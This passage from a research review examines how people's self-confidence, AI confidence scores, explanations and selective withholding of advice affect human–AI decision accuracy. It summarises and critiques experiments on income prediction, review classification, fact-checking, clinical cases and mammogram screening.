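The way the bets paid out explains the weak result for betting. A right answer won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so people who thought they were more likely right than wrong would earn the most on average by betting all 10 coins, whether they put their chance of being right at 60% or 90%. At 200 coins to the dollar, they also never had more than 5 cents at stake.

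People in the control group had the worst calibration, but they gave the appropriateness of their own confidence higher ratings than people who had thought of the opposite or received feedback. Users are therefore unlikely to ask for this kind of help.

The third study tested whether corrected self-confidence changes how people use an AI. All 117 participants saw the AI's answers with confidence scores, but 57 of them first went through the feedback session. The session improved their calibration, and when they disagreed with the AI, they chose the answer with the higher confidence more often than the other participants did. They didn't switch more or less often overall. This is the best evidence from the three studies that changing self-confidence changes reliance, because the researchers assigned the feedback at random.

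The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret, because the feedback group had practised on 20 cases and seen the right answers, so it had probably learned more about incomes as well as about itself. The group was right on 78% of cases before it saw any advice, above the AI's 75%. Its final accuracy was higher than the control group's, but not significantly higher than its own accuracy before advice. A fairer control group would have done the same 20 cases and seen the right answers without any information about its calibration.

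Under-reliance also fell in the feedback group. But this measure counts all errors on cases where the AI was right, so it falls when people get better at doing the task on their own. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference on a stricter measure, final accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

The feedback group made fewer errors than the control group on cases where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more on cases where it didn't. If the 20 cases had the same mix as in the first study, confidence matched correctness on 13 (nine right answers with high scores and four wrong answers with low scores) and not on the other seven (six right answers with low scores and one wrong answer with a high score). People who follow whichever side is more confident, themselves or the AI, tend to do well on the 13 and badly on the seven. Ma and colleagues therefore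 advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they work on the user's.

### Self-confidence drifts towards the AI's score

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person's confidence depends on the AI's, which contradicts the confidence gap's assumption that the two are independent. In the study, 270 people judged incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, and then alone again. The AI, a random forest, was right on 80% of its cases, and its confidence scores also averaged 80%. Participants were right 64% of the time without help. Even in the second round, they entered their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's.

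Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's average of 80%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first round to the second. In the third round, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The change did not depend measurably on whether the AI advised the person, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched.

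Self-confidence moved only about 2 percentage points closer to the AI's confidence, assuming the distance between the two varied about as much in the rest of the experiment as it did in the second round. In that round, the distance averaged 7.9 points among people who used the AI as an adviser, with a standard deviation of 5.2.

That movement made most people's calibration worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took their confidence further from their real accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation fell to 0.06 in the second round and 0.03 in the third, neither distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues take this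 fall as a sign of worse calibration, but it could be partly due to chance because the first correlation was already weak.

The drift can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the AI's score is 76% and a person who is right 64% of the time is 75% sure. She follows the AI. After a drift of 2 points she is 77% sure, so she keeps her own answer, which lowers her expected accuracy on that case by 12 points. However, a 2-point drift matters only when the two confidences are very close. With scores spread as widely as in this experiment, it would change which answer people choose in at most about 8% of cases and lower overall accuracy by roughly one point. The drift would also complicate human-aligned calibration, in which developers adjust the AI's score to each level of self-confidence, because the adjustment would no longer fit once users changed how they report their confidence.

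The evidence that the AI's scores caused the drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Every participant saw the same AI with the same average score, and nobody did all three rounds without an AI. Most people started below 80%, so practice alone could have moved them closer to it by making them more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above 80% became less confident, but people whose first measurement is unusually high or low tend to be closer to the average when measured again, even if nothing has affected them. A better test would randomly give people AIs with average scores of 60% or 80%, as in the city-photograph experiment, and see whether their confidence in their own first answers moved in different directions.

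Li and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to be told after each case whether they had been right. These participants drifted less (0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 without feedback), and in the third round their distance from the AI's average was no longer reliably different from their distance in the first. This makes sense because the feedback showed most of them that they were right much less than 80% of the time.

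Participants who used the AI as an adviser also stated their confidence in their final decision. This differed from the AI's average confidence by 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 points for their confidence in their first answer. This second shift toward the AI's confidence was more reasonable, because about 88% of final decisions matched the AI's answer.

### Self-confidence after good and bad outcomes

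Feedback can also mislead people about themselves when the outcome depends partly on the AI. According to Li and colleagues, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people became more confident in themselves after positive feedback and less confident after negative feedback. When the AI became less accurate, people made more mistakes with it, received more negative feedback, and lost confidence in themselves as well. The AI in this study did not display confidence scores.

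Chong and colleagues also found that people were more likely to accept the AI's advice when they had little confidence in themselves. Together, these results suggest that an AI that gets worse could lower its users' self-confidence and so make them more inclined to follow it. Its errors should also reduce their confidence in the AI, which would make them less inclined to follow it. The net effect depends on which kind of confidence falls further and which has more influence on the decision. Chong and colleagues' results suggest that self-confidence may have more influence, but this evidence is correlational, like the result of the puzzle study.

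### Who gains most from an AI's probabilities

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured self-confidence with a much larger sample and more trials. They showed 732 people recruited online 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Half of those pictured were over 21. They offered a $5 bonus under a rule that made reporting honest probabilities the best strategy, and gave no feedback. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs and was told that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

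Caplin and colleagues used the photographs that everyone judged without help to measure two things. Ability is the share of photographs on which the person's probability was on the correct side of 50%. Calibration compares her confidence with that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time scores −0.15. The researchers then estimated how the benefit of the AI depends on both:

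accuracy = α0 + α1 × ability + α2 × calibration + AI × (β0 + β1 × ability + β2 × calibration)

The variable AI is 1 for people who saw the AI's probabilities and 0 for the others. The key quantity is β2, the extra benefit that better-calibrated people get from the AI at the same level of ability.

The AI improved accuracy on average, and it helped less able people more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better benefited 20% more. If the AI added 5 points for the average person, it would add 6 for them. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most.

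With this definition, two people of equal ability can differ in calibration only if their average confidence differs, so the result fits the confidence gap well. If two people are both right 65% of the time, one who is 67% sure will give more weight to an AI at 75% than one who is 85% sure. But the definition doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether people know which of their answers are wrong. Caplin and colleagues report that the result also holds for other measures, including one that compares confidence with accuracy at different confidence levels.

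Caplin and colleagues assigned the AI at random, so the average benefit they measured was caused by the AI, but they couldn't randomly assign people's ability or calibration. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or better with probabilities, which would help them use any numerical advice. This matters for the paper's estimate that the AI would narrow the performance gap between people almost twice as much if everyone were well calibrated. The estimate relies on the assumption that correcting a person's self-confidence would let her benefit from the AI as much as people who were already well calibrated. Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this assumption, and their feedback session did not reliably improve accuracy in cases where people and the AI disagreed.

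Caplin and colleagues adapted their design from an experiment on how radiologists weight an AI's probabilities, but chose faces because anyone can judge them without training. The size of the benefit may therefore differ for specialists.

### Advice from generative AI

People who write with a language model's help can take parts of its advice instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied this with a planning task. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with advice that GPT-4 had generated in advance. The advice had no confidence score, so participants rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 7, before and after each plan.

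In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the advice. Those who asked for it tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as the confidence gap predicts. Afterwards, people who had used the advice were more confident in the AI than before, while those who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Seeing the advice may have changed their confidence, or the two groups may already have been different.

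The second study separated these explanations by randomly deciding which of 300 people saw the AI's advice. Seeing the advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. But they rated how confident they had been "in planning this event" after each plan, and some may have counted the AI's help as part of their own performance. The study doesn't show whether they would feel equally confident planning the next event alone.

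The extra confidence was not entirely justified. The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice. People who chose to use the advice, or relied on it heavily, wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step. Colombatto and colleagues suggest the plans were more detailed because the AI's text was long. If people judge their plan by its length, advice can make them more confident but less thorough.

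### Shaping self-confidence on purpose

If people switch too little when they are sure and too much when they are not, a system could try to influence how sure they feel. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this deliberately, to bring people's confidence to a chosen level. The feedback used by Ma and colleagues was instead meant to make people's confidence match their accuracy.

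In their experiment, 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They moved a slider to show their prediction and how sure they were, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final decision. The researchers randomly described the AI as 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's prediction when it differed from their first one.

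| Self-confidence before advice | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 16% | 30% | 23% |
| At or below the median | 40% | 45% | 42% |

Describing the AI as more accurate almost doubled how often confident people switched to its prediction, but made no reliable difference among unsure people. The experiment assigned these descriptions at random, so the increase can be attributed to them. The difference between confident and unsure people is a correlation, because the experiment didn't control how sure people were of each prediction.

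Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that shaping people's self-confidence could improve their joint performance with an AI by nearly 50%. But they base this estimate on relative changes in how often people accept advice, not on changes in accuracy. In the table, for instance, unsure people accept advice from the AI described as 80% accurate 45% of the time, and confident people accept it 30% of the time, a relative difference of about 50%.

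The gain in accuracy would be much smaller. Suppose a system could make people unsure whenever the AI was right and confident whenever it was wrong, and that they then accepted the AI's advice at the average rates for unsure and confident people, 42% and 23%. When their confidence is left alone, they accept it 32% of the time. The system would produce about 9 to 11 more right decisions per 100 cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and no more where they agreed. If they disagreed on 40% of cases, overall accuracy would rise by about 4 percentage points.

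Even that result assumes two things that no real system could deliver. The first is perfect control over people's confidence, which Takayanagi and colleagues state as a condition of their estimate. The second is information about whether the AI is right in each case. A system with that information could correct the AI's answer and would have no reason to influence the user's confidence. A working system would have to rely on the AI's confidence score instead, so the quality of that score would limit how well it could do.

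The evidence on feasibility is also limited. Simple machine-learning models could use people's traits and the text they read to predict whether their self-confidence was above or below the median with 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and randomly chose which one each person read. People's confidence was significantly related to the tone. A system could therefore change confidence somewhat by rewording the evidence, but an upbeat summary may also make people expect the price to rise, whether or not it will.

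## Experiments that compare confidence scores with explanations

Designers can give users reasons for the AI's answer instead of trying to change how sure users feel. They hope that a wrong answer will come with bad reasons that users can spot. A confidence score is usually easier to display and quicker to read, so an explanation is worth adding only if it helps people more than the score does, or helps those who already have the score.

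### Bars beside income predictions

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score in their income task with a bar chart, in which each of eight bars showed how far one fact about a person had pushed the model's prediction. Orange bars indicated a push towards an income above $50,000 and blue bars a push towards an income below it. A ninth bar showed the prediction for someone average in every respect. The researchers thought that when the model was uncertain, there might be no bar that stood out, which would warn people to be careful.

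People who saw the bars switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of AI confidence, unlike people who saw the score. Final accuracy did not differ reliably among people who saw the bars, the score or only the AI's answer (p = .457).

Only nine people saw the bars. Zhang and colleagues recruited them separately and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to see bars or scores. One of the p-values is also implausibly low. The overall test of differences in switching gave p = .028, but the follow-up comparison of scores with bars gave p < .001. With three groups of nine, the follow-up could not have produced a p-value below about .02 if it had treated each person as one observation, so it probably counted each person's five score bands separately.

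The bars did contain the model's confidence, but participants would have had to add up nine of them by eye to see it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the bars with the Shapley method, which makes the contributions add up to the model's output. For example, if the bars are in log-odds and the orange ones exceed the blue ones by 1.6, the model's confidence is 83%.

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) compared four displays, including explanations alone and explanations combined with the model's uncertainty. The display affected how much people's reliance varied with the model's confidence (p = .001). With explanations alone, reliance on high-confidence and low-confidence predictions differed by less than 2 percentage points.

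### An AI about as accurate as its users

Some earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than its users. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations there made people accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. If people switched to the AI's answer in an additional 20% of cases, regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would rise by about 7 points with that 36-point gap and would not change if they and the AI were equally accurate.

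In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks, with about 100 people per display. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that newer models have long surpassed.

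| Task | People alone (pilot study) | AI alone | Relative gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | 9% |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | 2% |
| LSAT questions | 67% | 65% | 20% |

A control group worked without the AI. Everyone else saw its answer and confidence score together with the question, and some also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

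- The first gave reasons for the AI's answer only. In the reviews, a program highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote arguments of one or two sentences.
- The second gave reasons for the AI's two most likely answers, so people also saw the case against its choice.
- The third was adaptive. It gave reasons for the AI's answer alone when the score was high and for both answers when it was low. The dividing line for the reviews was the median score, about 89%.

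Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In the review tasks they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn the bonus by always following it.

### Complementary performance without explanations

People who saw only the AI's answer and score were more accurate than both the control group and the AI in all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the control group and 84% for the AI. No kind of explanation reliably increased accuracy further. People who also saw reasons for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time on beer reviews, and the margin of error rules out a benefit of more than about 0.6 percentage points. This null result is therefore much more informative than the one from nine people in the income task.

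The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews with the highest confidence scores but only 18 of the 25 with the lowest. Suppose a participant follows the AI on the 25 high-scoring reviews and gets 82% of the others right by herself. She will be right on 44.5 of the 50 reviews, or 89%, the same as the average for people who saw the score. Participants may have reached that figure in another way, but the example shows why a score could help here and not in the income task, where people did worse than the AI at every level of confidence.

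The explanations added nothing to overall accuracy because they made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, reasons for the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point on those offsets a loss of about 5 points on the other 8.

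The way the program chose its highlights helps explain this. It selected words that supported the AI's answer, and a mixed review contains some praise even if its verdict is negative. In one example, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive with a confidence score of 62.7%, and the display highlighted the most positive sentence, so someone who read only that sentence would have agreed with the AI.

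Book reviews were an exception, where showing people reasons for the AI's answer improved their accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes in this task unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes. But each person saw only eight wrong answers, so the improvement is less than half a review per person.

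Adaptive explanations reduced agreement with the AI at low scores, as the researchers intended, compared with explanations that gave only the case for its answer. But people's final accuracy was no better than with the score alone. The AI was right in 18 of the 25 reviews even when its score was low, so a general increase in doubt affected more right answers than wrong ones. Doubting the AI also helps only when the person's own answer is better.

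Explanations with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not reliably raise accuracy either, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a human expert's adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The gap was 16 percentage points for book reviews and 18 for LSAT questions.

Every explanation in this study appeared beside a score, so the results show that explanations added little to scores, but not how well explanations would have worked alone. The LSAT scores were also inflated, because Bansal and colleagues rescaled them so that the top two of four options added up to 100%. If those two options had real probabilities of 50% and 30%, the first would have appeared as 63%.

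### Explaining the AI's doubts

An explanation can also give reasons for the AI's uncertainty. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in a fact-checking task with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model from 2024. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict (true or false) and a certainty percentage. For each claim, they could open two documents the model had based its verdict on, and then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

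One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. A third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, citing a passage that said a well-placed windmill needs no more than three years to generate the energy used to build it. Another third saw an explanation of the certainty, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered it. The rest saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage.

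Certainty was above 50% for half the claims and below 50% for the other half, and the model was right on half of them. In the last column of the table, a good decision means using a right verdict or declining a wrong one.

| Shown with the certainty score | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Used verdicts with high certainty | Used verdicts with low certainty | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
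| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 58% | 46% | 70% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 66% | 50% | 68% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 64% | 44% | 69% |

Explanations made no reliable difference to how often people used the model's verdicts (p = .164). They also did not change how much people's reliance depended on certainty or on whether the model was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, adds a separate test for wrong verdicts, which also found no reliable difference (p = .307). Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so individual rates could vary widely by chance, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 13 percentage points between displays.

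The experiment shows that people respond to a certainty figure, but it doesn't show that the figure helps them. The researchers balanced right and wrong verdicts across high and low certainty, so a verdict with high certainty was no more likely to be right than one with low certainty. People still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers derived the percentage from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it was not a confidence score in the usual sense. The model chose between "true", "false" and "not enough information", which means its preferred answer always had a probability of at least 33%, and the 31% cannot be that probability.

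People mostly told right verdicts from wrong ones by reading the documents. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the certainty figure in 31%. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. So the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions worse. Since everyone had access to the documents, the study didn't test what explanations would do without them. Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation could mislead people by quoting evidence out of context, which is harder to notice in longer documents.

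### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

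The researchers then checked which features of the experiments went with better or worse results. The table shows the average difference between the combination and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence shown | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Explanation shown | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

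Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a statistically significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Performance depended far more on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Combining them raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to such displays and instead study how to divide work between people and AI.

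The analysis is good evidence that adding a score or an explanation does not usually make a human–AI pair outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. It is much weaker evidence that scores have no effect. Results with scores were 0.17 standard deviations better than those without, with a margin of error from about −0.11 to 0.45 if the two estimates are independent. That range includes the improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation that Marusich and colleagues found when they showed people probabilities in a randomised comparison.

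The experiments that showed scores also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to show scores in harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The coding also recorded only whether a score was present, so a well-calibrated score and a misleading one counted the same. Averaging can also hide opposite effects, such as the gain with the best image classifier and the loss with the worst in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that features probably interact, but they had too few studies to test this. Their preregistered plan listed explanations among the features, but not confidence.

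### How likely an answer is and why the AI gave it

A score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, which can change that estimate only if the reasons look different when the answer is wrong. Suppose a user reads the explanations that a calibrated AI gives with its 80% answers, and finds a flaw in 60% of those for wrong answers and 10% of those for right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right is then

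0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40% if she finds a flaw

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 90% if she finds none

If she found flaws equally often in both kinds of explanation, the chance would stay at 80% whatever she found. The highlighted words in the beer reviews were probably close to this case, since the program could find supporting words for almost any verdict. A user should then ignore the explanation, but people tend to find it convincing. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which showed no scores, explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

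Explanations should help most when checking a reason is easier than finding the answer. For example, a fact-checker can see whether a document contains the passage the AI relies on, and a programmer can run the test that supposedly proves a bug. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reports that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching. But the study analysed naturalistic decisions, so the answers with specific evidence may also have been better.

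Explanations should also help when a user has information that the AI lacks. If an explanation shows that an AI predicted a low income for a man because he works few hours, a user who knows that he owns the company can see what the prediction left out. A confidence score wouldn't show her this. Explanations can also expose a fault that affects many cases. Zhang and colleagues mention research in which explanations revealed that an image classifier relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A developer who notices this can correct the model, even if its confidence scores gave no sign of a problem.

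An explanation gives users few ways to check an AI's prediction of a stranger's income from eight facts. A user can agree that education and long hours raise people's incomes and still not know whether this person earns more than $50,000. The reasons may all be sound and the prediction still wrong, because the eight facts don't determine a person's income. A confidence score can express that uncertainty as a number.

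## Withholding advice when the AI's confidence is low

A confidence score normally appears beside the AI's advice, and the user decides how far to trust the advice. A developer can instead use the score to decide whether to show the advice. Hiding advice when the score is low protects users from weak advice, but it helps only if they make better decisions without that advice.

### Thresholds and coverage

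In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes the method as giving up coverage for lower risk. Suppose an AI gives half of all cases a score of 90% and the other half 60%, and these scores match its accuracy. A threshold of 75% reduces its coverage to 50% and its error rate on the cases it answers from 25% to 10%. The error rate falls only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

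*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Under Chow's rule, the AI should refuse when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the loss from refusing. The rule for when a user should check an answer has the same form.

If an error costs $100 and passing the case to a person who is always right costs $20, the AI should answer when its score is at least 80%. If the person is right on only 90% of such cases, passing one on costs $20 for her time plus an average of $10 for her errors, so the AI should answer when its score is at least 70%. The best threshold therefore depends on how well people do on the cases they receive.

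Developers can build a threshold into the work in several ways:

- The AI decides the confident cases alone, and a person decides the rest. Agarwal and colleagues make the case for dividing work in this way between radiologists and AI.
- A person decides every case but sees advice only when the AI is confident.
- A person decides every case, and when the AI is not confident, a message says that it has deferred to her.

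### When withholding helps

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases, of which 700 score above the threshold. People's final decisions on those 700 are right 92% of the time. On the other 300, people are right 66% of the time alone and 63% of the time with the AI's weak advice in view. If the system withholds the weak advice, 644 + 198 decisions are right, or 84.2%. If it advises throughout, 644 + 189 are right, or 83.3%. In general,

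gain from withholding = share of cases withheld × (accuracy without advice − accuracy with advice)

where both accuracies refer to the withheld cases. Here the gain is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 percentage points.

The formula does not include the AI's accuracy, so an AI that is right on 60% of the withheld cases can still help someone who is right on 66%, if she mostly follows it when it is right. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was lowest, so withholding advice in those cases would probably have made their decisions worse.

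The calculation also assumes that people who see no advice decide as they would if there were no AI. But a user who normally gets advice can infer from its absence that the score was low, so withholding advice still gives her a crude confidence score. She might look more carefully, or she might think the AI found nothing.

### What people do when the AI defers

Bondi and colleagues tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 pictures contained an animal. A group of image classifiers had deferred on all 80 because its score fell in an uncertain middle range. Each picture came with one of four messages, assigned at random. The last two figures in the table follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

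| Message | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Pictures marked as deferred were no harder than the others, so the 3.5-point gain must come from how people responded to the message. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated more, but they did not measure how long people took.

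Showing people the AI's prediction did more harm than good. On its own, the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which made the overall loss about 2 points. The AI was right on 58% of all the pictures on which it deferred, and with that mix the loss would shrink to 0.7 points.

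People also struggled with the same pictures as the AI. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66% of the pictures the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had set the threshold using past answers from volunteers who were right about 96% of the time overall. A person's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they will do on the cases an AI passes to them.

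Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome response to withheld advice. They asked 259 American clinicians to make treatment decisions in written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real records. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with a model that gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A randomly chosen group saw every score. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The table covers decisions about the conditions whose scores were marked.

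| | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the overall difference between 62% and 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory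 and the two groups also differed in age and training.

The experiment shows how clinicians respond when the AI withholds a prediction, but it does not show how well a confidence threshold works. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real threshold would also withhold many correct predictions, which would make the benefit smaller.

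### Advice that depends on the person's first answer

A system that takes the user's initial answer into account can withhold advice the user does not need. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested such a system with 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the risk that each would break the terms of their release before trial. An algorithm also estimated the risk, and a second model determined whether the worker saw that estimate. The second model was trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. It used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the worker's initial answer, so it did more than apply a threshold to a confidence score.

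The scores in the table are one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Whenever it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Workers given selective advice saw the algorithm's estimate for only 37% of defendants, yet they scored slightly higher than workers who always saw it, a statistically reliable difference. They would have scored higher still, about 0.80, by copying the algorithm every time. They rated fewer of the defendants who kept to the terms as high-risk than the constant-advice group did (23% against 38%), but missed more of those who broke the terms (51% against 42%).

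Workers gave far more weight to advice that appeared only sometimes. Within the random group, workers who happened to see less advice followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. If users respond to a confidence threshold in the same way, they will follow the remaining advice more often, including wrong advice given with high confidence.

In this design, advice appears when the system predicts that the person's answer is further from the truth than the algorithm's. The absence of advice therefore suggests that her first answer was good, whereas with a confidence threshold it suggests that the case is hard.

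### Simulations on past mammograms and X-rays

Breast cancer screening suits selective prediction because radiologists read many images and most show no cancer. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used German screening records to simulate a system with two score thresholds. The system classified exams below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and it kept the radiologist's original decision for the rest.

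The table gives results for two clinics whose data were not used in training. It covers 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to match a real screening population.

| Who decides | Exams correctly cleared by the AI | Cancers found | Normal exams correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Radiologist and AI, most clearing | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Radiologist and AI, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
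| Radiologist and AI, least clearing | 44.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% |

At the main setting, the combination beat the radiologist on both measures, although the AI did worse than the radiologist on both when it decided every case. The best setting for a clinic depends on how many more false alarms and how much extra reading it will accept to detect another cancer. The setting that clears the most exams produces the fewest false alarms, while the one that clears the fewest finds 5 percentage points more of the cancers.

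The results come from a simulation in which no radiologist worked with the system. It assumes that the AI's confident decisions stand and that radiologists judge the remaining exams as they did in the past. The data include only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so the study couldn't measure how the AI handles cancers that both readers missed. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

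Setting thresholds by trial and error requires many cases with known outcomes. With few cancers in the data, several thresholds can look equally good and then perform differently on new patients. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this problem, CoDoC. From past cases, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, smooths the estimates, and refers a case to the clinician when the clinician seems more likely to be right. It gave nearly the same results as an ordinary threshold search when data were plentiful and better results in an American dataset with few cancers.

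CoDoC's results also come from simulations on past data. In British screening, where two radiologists read each exam and a third may settle disagreements, the system would have reduced the average number of readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. It would have found as many cancers while recalling 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48.

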